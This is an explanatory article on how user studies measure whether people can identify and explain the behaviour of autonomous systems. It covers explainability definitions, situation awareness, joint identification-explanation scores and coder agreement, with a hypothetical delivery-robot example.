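# Measuring whether people can explain the behaviour of autonomous systems, and not only identify it

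## What is measured when people analyse an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses its actions without step-by-step human instruction. To judge, diagnose or correct such a system, people still have to read its plan before it acts, watch it at work, or go through its records afterwards. This is called human-in-the-loop analysis. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make it easier by having the system, or a separate tool, show people an explanation. They then run user studies to find out whether the explanation helped, but these studies measure quite different things under similar names.

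The people who do the analysis also have different decisions to make. A developer debugging a system must find what produced a behaviour and decide what to change. An operator supervising a working machine must decide, often within seconds, whether to step in. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) surveys the needs of such groups and adds regulators and insurers, who check whether a system meets legal standards and is dependable. An accident investigator works later and more slowly, and must establish what happened and why. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the engineering body IEEE's draft standard for autonomous systems, describes the separate levels of transparency the draft defines for five groups: accident investigators, users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The IEEE later ratified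 the draft, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

In a hypothetical case, a company runs small delivery robots on city pavements, and a reviewer watches short clips and marks those in which a robot approaches a pedestrian unsafely. In one clip, a robot comes up behind a man who is looking at his phone and passes within a hand's breadth of him. The reviewer correctly marks the clip, and the company's safety team agrees with her. Her mark does not show whether she thinks the approach was unsafe because the gap was narrow or because the man could not see the robot coming. It also does not show whether she knows why the robot took that path.

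### Explainability as a property and as an effect

Researchers use the word "explainability" in two ways, and only one of them requires testing claims with human participants.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, place it in the person. They define explainability as the ability of the human user to understand the agent's logic, and keep "interpretability" and "transparency" for descriptions of that logic. Their notation makes the division clearer. Let L be the algorithm that the agent has learned from records R, each with features F, in order to predict targets T. An interpretation 𝕀 is a function that takes all of these and returns some representation of L's logic, for instance a list of the inputs that mattered most. The explanation 𝔼 is the understanding that the user reaches by way of it:

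𝔼 = 𝕀(L(R × F, T))

𝔼 must depend on the user as well as the software, because Rosenfeld and Richardson accept that two users may reach different values of 𝔼 from the same 𝕀. The formula has no symbol for the user, so read literally it makes 𝔼 an output of the software alone. Two further terms describe where understanding can go wrong. Explicitness is how readily the intended user can understand 𝕀, and faithfulness is how closely the logic in 𝕀 resembles the logic in L. A displayed explanation can have either property without the other.

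Other papers treat explainability as a property of the machine. In the *IEEE P7001* paper, transparency and explainability are properties that a system can have to varying degrees. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. It requires an explanation to give the features that led to the behaviour, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped it, so a ranking of important inputs is not enough. The output should also suit its audience, whether it arrives during the action, shortly after it, or in a forensic analysis of a complex failure. A delivery robot could meet this definition by printing an account of each manoeuvre, even if no reviewer had ever read one correctly, but under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition it would not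 yet be explainable to anybody.

Many papers do not make clear which of the two they mean. Beyer and colleagues kept 105 studies from 507 search results and found an explicit or implicit definition of explainability in only 56. They searched for systems that explain, interpret or diagnose themselves, so the proportion may differ in XAI as a whole. They also report that there is no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and that many researchers prefer computed scores because studies with people take time and money.

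Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 XAI papers from the Scopus database. Terms for human testing appeared in the titles or abstracts of 253, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, had tested their method with people. The figure is probably too low, because the published search string includes phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but omits "user study", a common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues anticipate errors in the search and point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. In a way, a more serious problem is that many of the 128 papers had only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

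### Three kinds of evaluation

A claim that people understand a system can be based on very different kinds of study. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies these studies by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For the delivery robot, the company's own reviewers would work through real clips with or without a displayed explanation, and the researchers would count the unsafe approaches each group caught. As a demanding baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much an explanation written by one person helps another do the same task. This kind of study directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is expensive and experts are hard to recruit.

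Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs. In the first, participants choose the better of two explanations. In the second, forward simulation, they receive an explanation and a new input and predict the system's output. The correct answer is what the system actually outputs, even when that output is wrong. In the third, counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. With the robot, forward simulation would involve predicting whether it will stop in a new street scene, and counterfactual simulation would involve looking at a scene in which it did not stop and saying what would have made it stop.

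Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as the sparsity of a model, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is reasonable once human studies have validated the type of model, or when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Without earlier human studies, a shorter list of rules is not evidence that people understand the model better.

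None of the three human-grounded designs requires participants to explain in their own words why the system did what it did. Counterfactual simulation comes closest, but a participant may know that the robot would have stopped if the pedestrian had been a metre to the left without knowing what in the robot's planning would have made it stop.

### Tested and self-reported understanding

Studies with people produce two kinds of data, which published summaries often group together. A tested measure compares a participant's actions or answers with a reference answer, the class or reason that the researchers treat as correct. A self-reported measure records what participants think of their own understanding or of the system. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists both under "understanding". In one study it reviews, participants rated the statement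 that they understood how the AI had assessed a heart condition. In another, they had to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, a test that, unlike a self-rating, can show when a confident participant is mistaken.

Trust is ambiguous in the same way. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, another systematic review, finds that trust and understanding are the properties researchers evaluate most often. Some studies measure trust with a single question, and others by how often users follow the AI's recommendation. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises the literature by treating trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related but not interchangeable outcomes.

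Researchers who test understanding usually want to measure the participant's mental model, the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict and explain it. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. *GANterfactual*, a study of an AI that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, asked participants to predict the AI's decision for a given image and then to describe what they thought it paid attention to. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after they received an explanation, and rated their confidence each time, so that the researchers could measure the change. Predictions are easy to score, while descriptions give some view of the participant's reasons but require someone to judge whether those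 reasons are correct.

Experiments show that test results and ratings can differ. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with no explanation and with placebo explanations, which look like reasons but carry no useful information. The actionable explanations significantly improved performance, although not every comparison reached significance. Survey ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a researcher using only the survey might have concluded that placebo explanations were as good as actionable ones. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), ratings of the explanations also correlated only weakly, at .24 or less, with participants' accuracy in predicting an AI's decisions.

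Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, come closer to the reviewer's situation, although they studied a dashboard rather than a robot. The dashboard shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups of candidates. The researchers generated the candidate data and planted biases in it so they could verify the results. Thirty-five human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used the tool, and most of them correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. They did much worse on a nine-question test of how the fairness scores work, which covered facts, predictions and free-text explanations. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their earlier familiarity with the subject, not their test scores.

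So people can find the right group without a good understanding of the measure used to identify it. This may be partly because the dashboard gives every sufficiently large group an overall fairness score, and a participant could do much of the task by looking for the lowest one.

### Situation awareness and the information a person needs

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a vocabulary for these differences well before XAI existed. It grew out of aviation, where cockpit automation made it harder for pilots to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perception of the relevant elements of a situation (level 1), comprehension of what they mean (level 2), and projection of how they will develop in the near future (level 3).

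Endsley also devised a test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the screen and questions the operator about the situation, then compares the answers with the simulation's true state. In another technique, SART, operators rate their own awareness, often after a trial. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) uses both on people who work with groups of robots, because SART captures personal perception and SAGAT captures factual knowledge.

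Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply the three levels of situation awareness to explanations. Level 1 information covers what the system did or decided. Level 2 covers why it did so and what that means for its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, or would do if the circumstances changed. To find out which information a person needs, they recommend Endsley's goal-directed task analysis. The analyst lists the person's main goals, breaks them into sub-goals, writes down the decisions each sub-goal requires, and then identifies what the person must know at each level to make each decision.

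The procedure gives different results for different people when applied to the delivery robot. The reviewer decides whether to mark a clip, and for that she may need little more than the positions and speeds of the robot and the pedestrian. A developer decides what to repair, so he must know why the planner accepted such a small gap (level 2) and whether it would do the same with a child or a wheelchair user (level 3). Showing the developer's information to the reviewer might even do harm, since Sanneman and Shah warn that irrelevant detail confuses people and adds to their workload.

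They propose SAGAT-style questions to check whether an explanation has met these needs, and illustrate them with a rover that searches another planet for water. The engineer in charge of its battery would be asked for the current battery level (level 1), how much power the drive to the next location requires (level 2), and whether there is enough for both the drive and the scientific task there (level 3). The level 2 question fits their own definition badly, because an engineer could read the answer off a display without knowing why the rover chose the location. The earlier measures they survey are also weaker at level 2, which concerns reasons. For level 3 they found prediction and simulation tasks. For level 2 they found many survey-like questions about whether users felt they understood, although some studies had already put SAGAT-style comprehension questions to users.

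A total score can hide the level at which a person went wrong. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) scored each trial out of 30, with one point for each correct answer on perception, comprehension or projection. Someone who answered all ten perception questions and half of the others correctly would score 20, and so would someone who missed ten questions spread across all three levels. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising fleets of drones, analysed each level separately, which would distinguish these two people.

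The same difficulty is sharper with the reviewer's marks. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes level 1 as detecting and recognising relevant elements, and assigns their significance to level 2. Calling an approach "unsafe" sounds like a judgement of significance, and a careful reviewer may well be making one. But suppose that pedestrians in the clips tend to jump when a robot has come too close. A second reviewer could mark every clip in which somebody jumps and agree with the safety team nearly every time. Her score would look like the careful reviewer's, even though she had only detected and recognised an event, which is level 1, without considering what the robot did wrong.

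## How does identifying a situation differ from explaining why it belongs to a class?

The question "Why is this clip unsafe?" has at least three sensible readings, and an answer that is correct on one can be wrong on another. This makes it harder to tell the careful reviewer from the one who watches for jumps by asking them both that question.

### Three readings of "why"

This example adds invented details to the clip in which the robot passes within a hand's breadth of a man looking at his phone. The company defines an approach as unsafe if the robot comes within half a metre of a pedestrian. Mud covered the robot's left-hand sensor, so the planner did not register the man until the robot was beside him. The company also runs a classifier, a program trained on old clips to label new ones "safe" or "unsafe". It labelled this clip "unsafe" because the robot braked sharply at the end, as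 robots did in most of the unsafe clips used to train it.

| Reading of "why is this clip unsafe?" | What the question asks for | Correct answer for this clip |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The conditions of the class definition that the clip meets | The gap fell below half a metre |
| Causal | What brought the situation about | Mud blocked the sensor |
| Classifier | The features that led the classifier to assign the label | The robot braked sharply |

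The readings differ even more when the classifier makes a mistake. If a robot brakes sharply for a pigeon and the classifier labels the clip "unsafe", there is a correct explanation of why the classifier chose that label, even though the clip meets no condition of the definition.

Philosophers of science have also understood the word "explanation" in different ways. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) lists four: deduction, reasoning about causal mechanisms, statistical inference, and something relative to the people involved. Deduction fits the definitional reading fairly well, reasoning about mechanisms fits the causal reading, and statistical inference fits the classifier reading. On the fourth view, which of these is wanted depends on who is asking and why.

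The definitional reading is easiest to score when somebody has written the definition in a formal language. Signal temporal logic (STL) is such a language, for statements about quantities that change over time. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give the example of a room whose temperature will reach 25 degrees within the next 10 minutes and stay above 22 degrees for the following 60. Two of its operators are "eventually" (◇), for a condition that holds at some moment in an interval, and "always" (□), for one that holds throughout. If d is the gap in metres, a clip lasting T seconds is safe when

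□[0,T] (d ≥ 0.5)

An STL formula also yields a number called its robustness, which here is the smallest value of d − 0.5 during the clip. If the robot's closest distance to the man was 0.1 metres, the robustness is −0.4. The minus sign means the robot broke the requirement, and 0.4 is how many metres it fell short. Neither the formula nor the robustness includes any information about mud.

A formula can classify every case correctly and still omit part of a class's definition. Li and Tron (2024), in *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network that translates into signal temporal logic (STL) formulae, and tried it on 2,000 vessel tracks. Vessels in class 1 reach the harbour without reaching an island, those in class 2 reach the harbour and pass through the island, and those in class 3 return to the open sea without reaching either. When the network learned one formula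 per class, it made no errors. Its formula for class 2 was ◇[10,49] (y < 20.0), which Li and Tron translate as "reach island". The formula omits the harbour because only class 2 vessels go to the island, so reaching the island is enough to identify them. Li and Tron also trained the network on two attributes, reaching the harbour and reaching the island, and defined class 2 as having both. The network again made no errors, and this time its formulae covered the whole definition. A participant who says "it passed the island" has therefore correctly stated what distinguishes class 2 in these data, but has given only one of the two conditions for belonging to it.

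The causal reading requires different evidence. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, study criticality, which is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. Their main example is reduced friction between tyres and road, with a coefficient of 0.4 or less. They measure criticality as the larger of a braking score and a steering score. An analyst first draws a graph whose arrows stand for possible causal influences. For example, rain and freezing temperatures can put ice on the road, ice lowers friction, and low friction makes the vehicle harder to control. The analyst then asks whether the graph accounts for the low friction, how strongly low friction affects criticality, whether low friction explains the criticality that was measured, and how much a proposed safety rule would reduce the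 danger.

To answer questions about effects, Koopmann and colleagues use the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a chosen value in the model, removes whatever normally determines that variable, and leaves the rest of the model alone. The delivery robot shows why this is necessary. Mud and close passes might go together in the company's records simply because wet days bring both dirty sensors and pavements crowded with umbrellas. The two probabilities

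P(d < 0.5 | sensor clean) and P(d < 0.5 | do(sensor clean))

would then differ. The first is the frequency of close passes among robots whose sensors happened to be clean, mostly on dry days. The second is how often they would occur if the company cleaned every sensor and the weather and crowds stayed as they were. For a single clip the question is narrower still: would this robot have kept its distance from this man if its sensor had been clean?

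For the classifier reading, the correct answer depends on the information the classifier had. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, label a simulated driving scenario unsafe if the vehicle drifts from the centre of its lane, collides, or comes close enough to another road user to risk a collision. They then look for the features that best separate unsafe scenarios from safe ones. One of their two test suites has 61 candidate features, including rain, fog, the number of pedestrians and the speed of the nearest obstacle. The other has 15, which describe the shape of the road. Classifiers trained on the selected features predicted the label with high precision and recall without running the scenario, so they could not have been responding to a collision. The features they used also need not be causes. If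 most of the reckless cyclists happened to be in foggy scenarios, fog would predict danger even if the vehicle could see clearly through it.

Ferfoglia and colleagues separate the classifier reading from the definitional reading. Their system explains each classification with the STL formulae that contributed most to the decision. To describe a whole class, they instead use the training examples and their true labels, so that the model's biases don't affect the description. When the system misclassifies an example, they examine one formula for the true class and another for the predicted class. The formula for the predicted class can reveal the misleading pattern behind the error. In a user study of such errors, a participant who gave the true definition would be wrong if the researchers were scoring the classifier reading.

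Researchers therefore have to state which reading of "why" they score and word the question to match. Participants can take "Why is this clip unsafe?" either way. If half answer that the robot came too close, half answer that its sensor was dirty, and the reference answer is the dirty sensor, explanation accuracy will be 50% even if everybody knew both facts.

### Scoring the two answers together

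Tests of human drivers already require more than detecting a hazard. In *Attentional Differences in a Driving Hazard Perception Task in Adults with Autism*, participants watched clips filmed on the road and pressed the space bar when they saw a hazard developing. The clip then stopped and the experimenter asked what the hazard was, probing further if the reply was ambiguous, such as "it was the car" in a scene with several cars. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* describes a test in which the screen goes black just after the hazard begins, and participants write down what the hazard is, where it is and what happens next. Each answer earns up to two points. Neither test includes a direct question about why something is hazardous, although *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* treats understanding this as a separate step between detecting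 the hazard and anticipating what it will do.

When participants give both a class and a reason for every case, each case falls into one of four cells:

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification right** | a | b |
| **Identification wrong** | c | d |

With N = a + b + c + d cases in all, the cells give four scores:

- identification accuracy = (a + b) / N
- explanation accuracy = (a + c) / N
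- joint score = a / N
- share of identified cases that are also explained = a / (a + b)

Cell c contains cases that a participant explained correctly but put in the wrong class. For example, a reviewer might correctly report that mud had covered the sensor and that the robot noticed the man late, yet mark the clip "safe" because she thinks a hand's breadth is enough room. Under the definitional reading, the cell should be almost empty, because somebody who knows the half-metre limit and has seen the robot break it is unlikely to call the clip safe. Researchers can find these cases only if they ask for a reason in every case, including those the participant misidentified.

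Suppose the company tests two displays on 100 clips, some safe and some unsafe. Reviewers mark each clip as safe or unsafe and say what caused the robot to pass at the distance it did, a question that can be answered for safe clips too. With either display, they identify 80 clips correctly. They also correctly explain 60 of those 80 with display A, but only 30 with display B. With either display, they correctly explain 5 of the 20 clips they misidentified.

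| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Identified and explained (a) | 60 | 30 |
| Identified only (b) | 20 | 50 |
| Explained only (c) | 5 | 5 |
| Neither (d) | 15 | 15 |
| Identification accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Explanation accuracy | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Joint score | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Share of identified cases also explained | 0.75 | 0.375 |

A company that measured only identification would conclude that the displays were equally good and might buy the cheaper one, even though A's joint score is twice B's.

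The joint score is identification accuracy multiplied by the conditional share. For display A, it is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Both factors are worth reporting, because a reviewer can have a high conditional share despite very poor identification. For example, a reviewer who identifies 10 clips out of 100 and explains 9 of those 10 has a conditional share of 0.90 and a joint score of 0.09. The joint score can't be calculated from identification accuracy and explanation accuracy alone. Display A's values of 0.80 and 0.65 imply only that its joint score is between 0.45 (their sum minus one) and 0.65 (the smaller of the two).

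Medical imaging has dealt with a similar problem, in which observers must give a location rather than a reason. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes the localisation ROC curve, which is used when an observer has to say whether a scan contains a lesion and where it is. A detection counts as a success only if the observer also locates the lesion correctly. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports both case sensitivity, the share of cancer cases that readers rated as positive, and location sensitivity, which is in effect a joint score because it is the share of lesions that readers both located correctly and rated as positive.

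Strict marking can exaggerate a gap like the one between 80 and 30. *Finding cancer in mammograms* examines the claim that radiologists can tell that a breast contains a cancer without knowing where it is. The researchers counted a location as correct only if the mouse click fell inside the lesion or on its edge. Many of the "incorrect" clicks landed close by, so the radiologists who made them had some idea of where the lesion was. Similarly, some of the 50 clips in cell b for display B may have answers like "it didn't sense him properly", which is vague but partly right.

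Another weakness of the conditional share is that it can compare explanations of different items. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, apply this kind of score to language models that judge which of two answers is better. They assess a judge's stated reason only where its verdict was correct, and count the reason as good if it identifies the relevant error or criterion and does more than restate the verdict. On a set of difficult items, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3%. Li and colleagues describe these two older Google models as close in broad capability, and verdicts alone would not have revealed such a large difference. But each model's score covers only the items it got right, so a weak judge that gets only easy items right is assessed only on its reasons for easy items. The same could happen with the two displays if reviewers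 identified a different 80 clips with each, so a fair comparison should also look at the clips that both groups identified.

### How a right label comes from a wrong reason

Some correct identifications come from luck. A reviewer who knows the class of 60 clips and tosses a coin for the other 40 can expect to get 80 right. Correcting for guessing gives an estimate of how many answers were lucky but does not show which ones.

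Other correct answers come from habit. If 80 of the 100 clips happen to be unsafe, a reviewer who marks every clip "unsafe" scores 80 without watching any of them. She may have good reason to do this if her employer punishes missed dangers far more severely than false alarms. Researchers can detect the habit by reporting scores for safe and unsafe clips separately, since she gets all the unsafe ones right and all the safe ones wrong.

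A correlated cue is harder to spot, because it produces correct answers for both classes. The pedestrian's jump is one example, and the island in Li and Tron's naval data is another. Some researchers try to design tests that rule out confusion. The driving clips in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* each contain only one hazard, "to obtain an unambiguous response", so a driver cannot score by reacting to a cyclist just as a van pulls out. But the driver could still react to something that only accompanies the hazard, such as the brake lights of the car in front.

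Such cues work as long as conditions stay the same. A new vessel that passes through the island and turns back out to sea would satisfy the formula for class 2 without ever reaching the harbour. Similarly, a reviewer who relies on pedestrians jumping will do badly if the company starts to deliver near a care home, where people may not jump when a robot comes too close.

A wrong explanation does more harm when someone has to fix the problem. Koopmann and colleagues consider a rule that tells an automated vehicle to keep at least 5 metres from all other road users. The rule would lower the braking and steering scores on average, so it would look like a success. But it doesn't address friction, and they see no guarantee that it will help in other situations with the same cause, such as a car swerving on an icy road with nobody near it. It also makes the vehicle keep an unnecessary distance from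 parked cars. Because the rule doesn't address a known cause, developers can't use it to argue that they have dealt with the danger from low friction. The delivery company could make the same mistake if it blamed its close pass on speed and slowed its robots down, because there might be fewer close passes for a while even with the mud still on the sensor.

### Understanding as several abilities

The two-by-two table is based on the assumption that a person can understand a system in one way but not in another. Speith and colleagues have proposed a notion of understanding that allows for this, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, adopts it. On this view, a person understands something if and only if they have one or several abilities related to understanding. Speith and colleagues group these abilities into six clusters: recognising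 what a piece of information refers to, assessing whether a system's behaviour is adequate, predicting the behaviour, intervening to change it, explaining it, and designing such a system.

Marking a clip "unsafe" is normally assessing, and saying what caused the close pass is explaining. The clusters run roughly from less to more demanding, but a person can have a later ability without an earlier one. An engineer who has never worked near pedestrians might explain exactly how the robot chose its path and have no idea whether the path was acceptable. His answers would fall into cell c. Explaining and intervening are also separate abilities. A reviewer may correctly blame the planner but be unable to change its code. A mechanic may have learned that wiping the sensor helps without being able to say why.

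If this is right, a score for the ability that a given job requires is more useful than a single score for "understanding". Abilities are also more practical to study because researchers can observe them in what people do, unlike mental models. But a person may fail to show an ability for reasons that have little to do with understanding. For example, a reviewer who works in her second language may know why the robot came too close but be unable to express it clearly, so a study that scores her written answer will underestimate her.

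Stuart, who writes about AI in science, argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that skills matter rather than abilities. On his account, skills are task-specific, learnable and partly under a person's cognitive control, and the person must be responsible for having them. The difference could matter for display A. If it prints "left sensor blocked" and the reviewer copies this down, she can give the correct reason 60 times, but she has probably not acquired any skill in diagnosing robots. The joint score does not distinguish her from a reviewer who worked out the reason.

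### When identification is enough

Some jobs do not require an explanation. For example, a remote operator might watch several delivery robots and be able to stop any of them with a button. She has to notice that a robot is about to hit somebody and press the button in time. The robot keeps moving while she wonders whether the sensor or the planner is at fault. Judging by the scores alone, the two displays are equally good for her, and if B let her react faster, it would be the better one.

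Research on driving gives this view some support. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception*, a study of medicinal cannabis users, used a test in which people watch traffic and click as early as possible on any road user with whom they might come into conflict. The score is their average response time, and they do not have to explain their clicks. Half of the test's 60 clips came from an earlier 30-clip test, and scores on that earlier test predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving. So a test of identification alone can help predict how people drive. Understanding may still play a part, since drivers may spot conflicts early because they understand how such conflicts arise.

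Identification tests can also reveal whether reviewers are relying on correlated cues. If researchers suspect that reviewers are relying on jumping pedestrians, they can add clips in which a robot comes too close and nobody jumps, and others in which somebody jumps because a dog barks. Identification accuracy will fall if the suspicion is correct, and no one has to judge whether a written reason is good enough. For the emergency stop, this is probably the better test because it measures what the operator will have to do. However, the researchers must think of the cue beforehand, whereas a reviewer who writes "unsafe, because he jumped" can alert them to one they had not considered.

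Identification may also be enough for setting priorities. Neelofar and Aleti suggest using their predictions to decide which scenarios to simulate first, and a test engineer can do that without knowing why a scenario is likely to end badly. She needs to know the cause once the simulation has confirmed the danger and she has to decide what to change in the vehicle. After the remote operator has pressed the button, her colleagues also need to know the cause, because the label "unsafe" does not help them choose between cleaning the sensor, altering the planner and sending the robot out again.

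## How is a participant's explanation elicited and scored?

To calculate a joint score, researchers must get a reason from each participant and decide whether it is right. The way they ask can change the result, because a reviewer who could not have said unprompted why the robot passed so close may still recognise "mud on the left sensor" in a list of four causes.

Even the wording of a question can reveal a video's class. *RoboFAC* (2025), a framework for analysing robot arm failures, includes questions that state that the arm failed and then ask why. Anyone who reads such a question already knows the class, so the answer can be evidence of explanation but not of identification. "Why was this approach unsafe?" has the same problem. To measure both abilities, the delivery company could ask for the class first and prevent reviewers from changing it once they see the question about the cause.

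### Choosing a cause from a list

A list of possible causes is the easiest format to score, but it tests whether participants can recognise a cause rather than come up with one. It also tells them which causes to consider. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants tried to work out which event triggered an agent's faulty behaviour. Of the five whose approach the paper describes, four matched each video to a possible trigger on the list, and the fifth looked for patterns in the videos before turning to the list.

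Participants can also guess. Suppose that the reviewers who explained 60 of their 80 correctly identified clips with display A, and 30 with display B, chose each cause from four options. If they knew the cause of k clips and guessed evenly among the four options for the rest, then

observed correct = k + (80 − k)/4

This gives k ≈ 53 for display A and k ≈ 13 for display B. So A's reviewers knew about four times as many causes as B's, although their raw scores were only about twice as high.

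The correction depends on how people guess. If reviewers could always rule out two of the options, the 4 in the formula would become a 2, and k would be 40 for A and −20 for B. Because k is the number of clips whose causes reviewers know, it can't be negative, so B's reviewers can't have been guessing evenly between two options. They may have been drawn to a plausible wrong answer, and the correction can't allow for that.

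Another approach is to let participants answer that the cause cannot be determined. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models chose the cause of a robot's failure from a lettered list. In one round the list included a "cannot be determined" option, and in the other the models had to pick a cause. The researchers also varied the option's wording and position, since either might affect how often a model chose it. The design would suit human participants too, and for some clips "cannot be determined" would be the correct answer. However, cautious people will choose it more often than confident people who know no more.

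A display can also contain the answer. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about an AI model. Those who had seen explanations were better at identifying which features mattered most overall than those who had seen only predictions. The researchers were not surprised, because the explanations had included this information. The same group was also better at working out what the model would predict. This is better evidence that they had learned something, because the explanations did not spell out those predictions.

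### Free text and codebooks

Participants who write their own answer have no list to choose from, so a specific reason such as "the left sensor was dirty" is hard to guess. A vague reason such as "it didn't see him" is easier to guess because it fits almost any close pass, and its score depends on how generous the marker is. Participants can also copy the display's words. To make marking consistent, researchers write a codebook that defines each category and usually gives examples.

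*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* shows how much scores depend on how the coding categories are defined. Its 200 participants wrote down what pattern they thought an AI used to sort curves into two classes. Coders marked an answer "correct" if it named the local peaks or troughs that defined the classes, "incorrect" if it named something else, such as the overall trend, and "none" if it reported no pattern or described only the highlighting on the curve. For some participants, the highlighting was partly in the wrong place. They could accurately describe the features it covered and still be marked "incorrect", because the coders were scoring knowledge of the rule rather than how well people had read the display.

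Two coders marked all 200 answers independently and agreed on 173, or 86.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share on which the coders would agree if each handed out categories at random in their usual proportions. The paper gives κ = .745, which implies an expected agreement of about .47:

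(.865 − .47) / (1 − .47) ≈ .745

The coders settled their 27 disagreements by discussion, and the final counts were 37 correct, 126 incorrect and 37 none. Two coders who assigned categories at random in those proportions would agree on .185² + .63² + .185² ≈ .47 of the answers. The real coders agreed on .865 before discussion, so they achieved about three-quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance.

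The same coders also recorded whether each answer described only the highlighting. They agreed on 194 answers, or 97%, but kappa was only .841 because most answers fell into one category, which put expected agreement at about .81 this time. When categories are this uneven, kappa can be low even if coders rarely disagree. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), two research assistants applied 14 yes-or-no codes to the answers of 43 students. They agreed on at least 88.4% of the answers for every code, yet the lowest kappa was .449. *Me and My Bot* (2026) attributes a similar gap in its own results to the dominance of one category. For rare codes, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) instead uses Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. Readers can judge any of these figures better if researchers also publish the raw agreement and the number of answers in each category.

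A better codebook can improve coders' agreement. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six coders classified 198 transcripts, and their agreement with the author's labels ranged from κ = .84 to .91. When the same coders used an earlier, simpler set of rules, agreement ranged from .68 to .81.

Researchers increasingly use language models to score explanations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that sufficiently capable models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with each other. However, measured agreement can depend on which answers are tested. *The As-If Machine* (2026) compares a model with two human raters on 200 answers, 100 drawn at random and 100 selected using the model's own labels. The model's kappa with the two raters was .91 and .80 on all 200 answers, but .71 and .66 on the random sample, where the raters' kappa with each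 other was .80. The random sample is the fairer test, although it leaves a lot of uncertainty.

Agreement among several models is not enough to validate their scores either. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code students' answers, and cautions that agreement among them establishes reliability, not validity against human judgement. When scoring explanations, three models could all wrongly accept "it didn't see him" as a diagnosis of a muddy sensor.

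### Marking features, naming changes and proposing repairs

In another format, participants mark the features that decided the outcome. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell apart two invented animals made of blocks. The position of the legs defined the animals, but the researchers arranged the training images so that colour and block shape were also related to the class. They asked 240 participants to rate each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers chose this over asking participants to predict the classifier's output, which people in an earlier study had found very difficult. They also decided against asking whether the model was fit for use, because people in their pilot studies said yes even when they knew it was biased.

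A participant who guesses at random will get about half of these ratings right, so researchers need to compare how often people mark relevant features with how often they mark irrelevant ones. *Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier test with 30 participants, in which 43% noticed that colour influenced the classifier and 47% noticed that rotation did. Only 10% and 17% wrongly marked the two irrelevant attributes. Participants who were guessing would have marked all four attributes about half the time, so the gap suggests that they could tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones.

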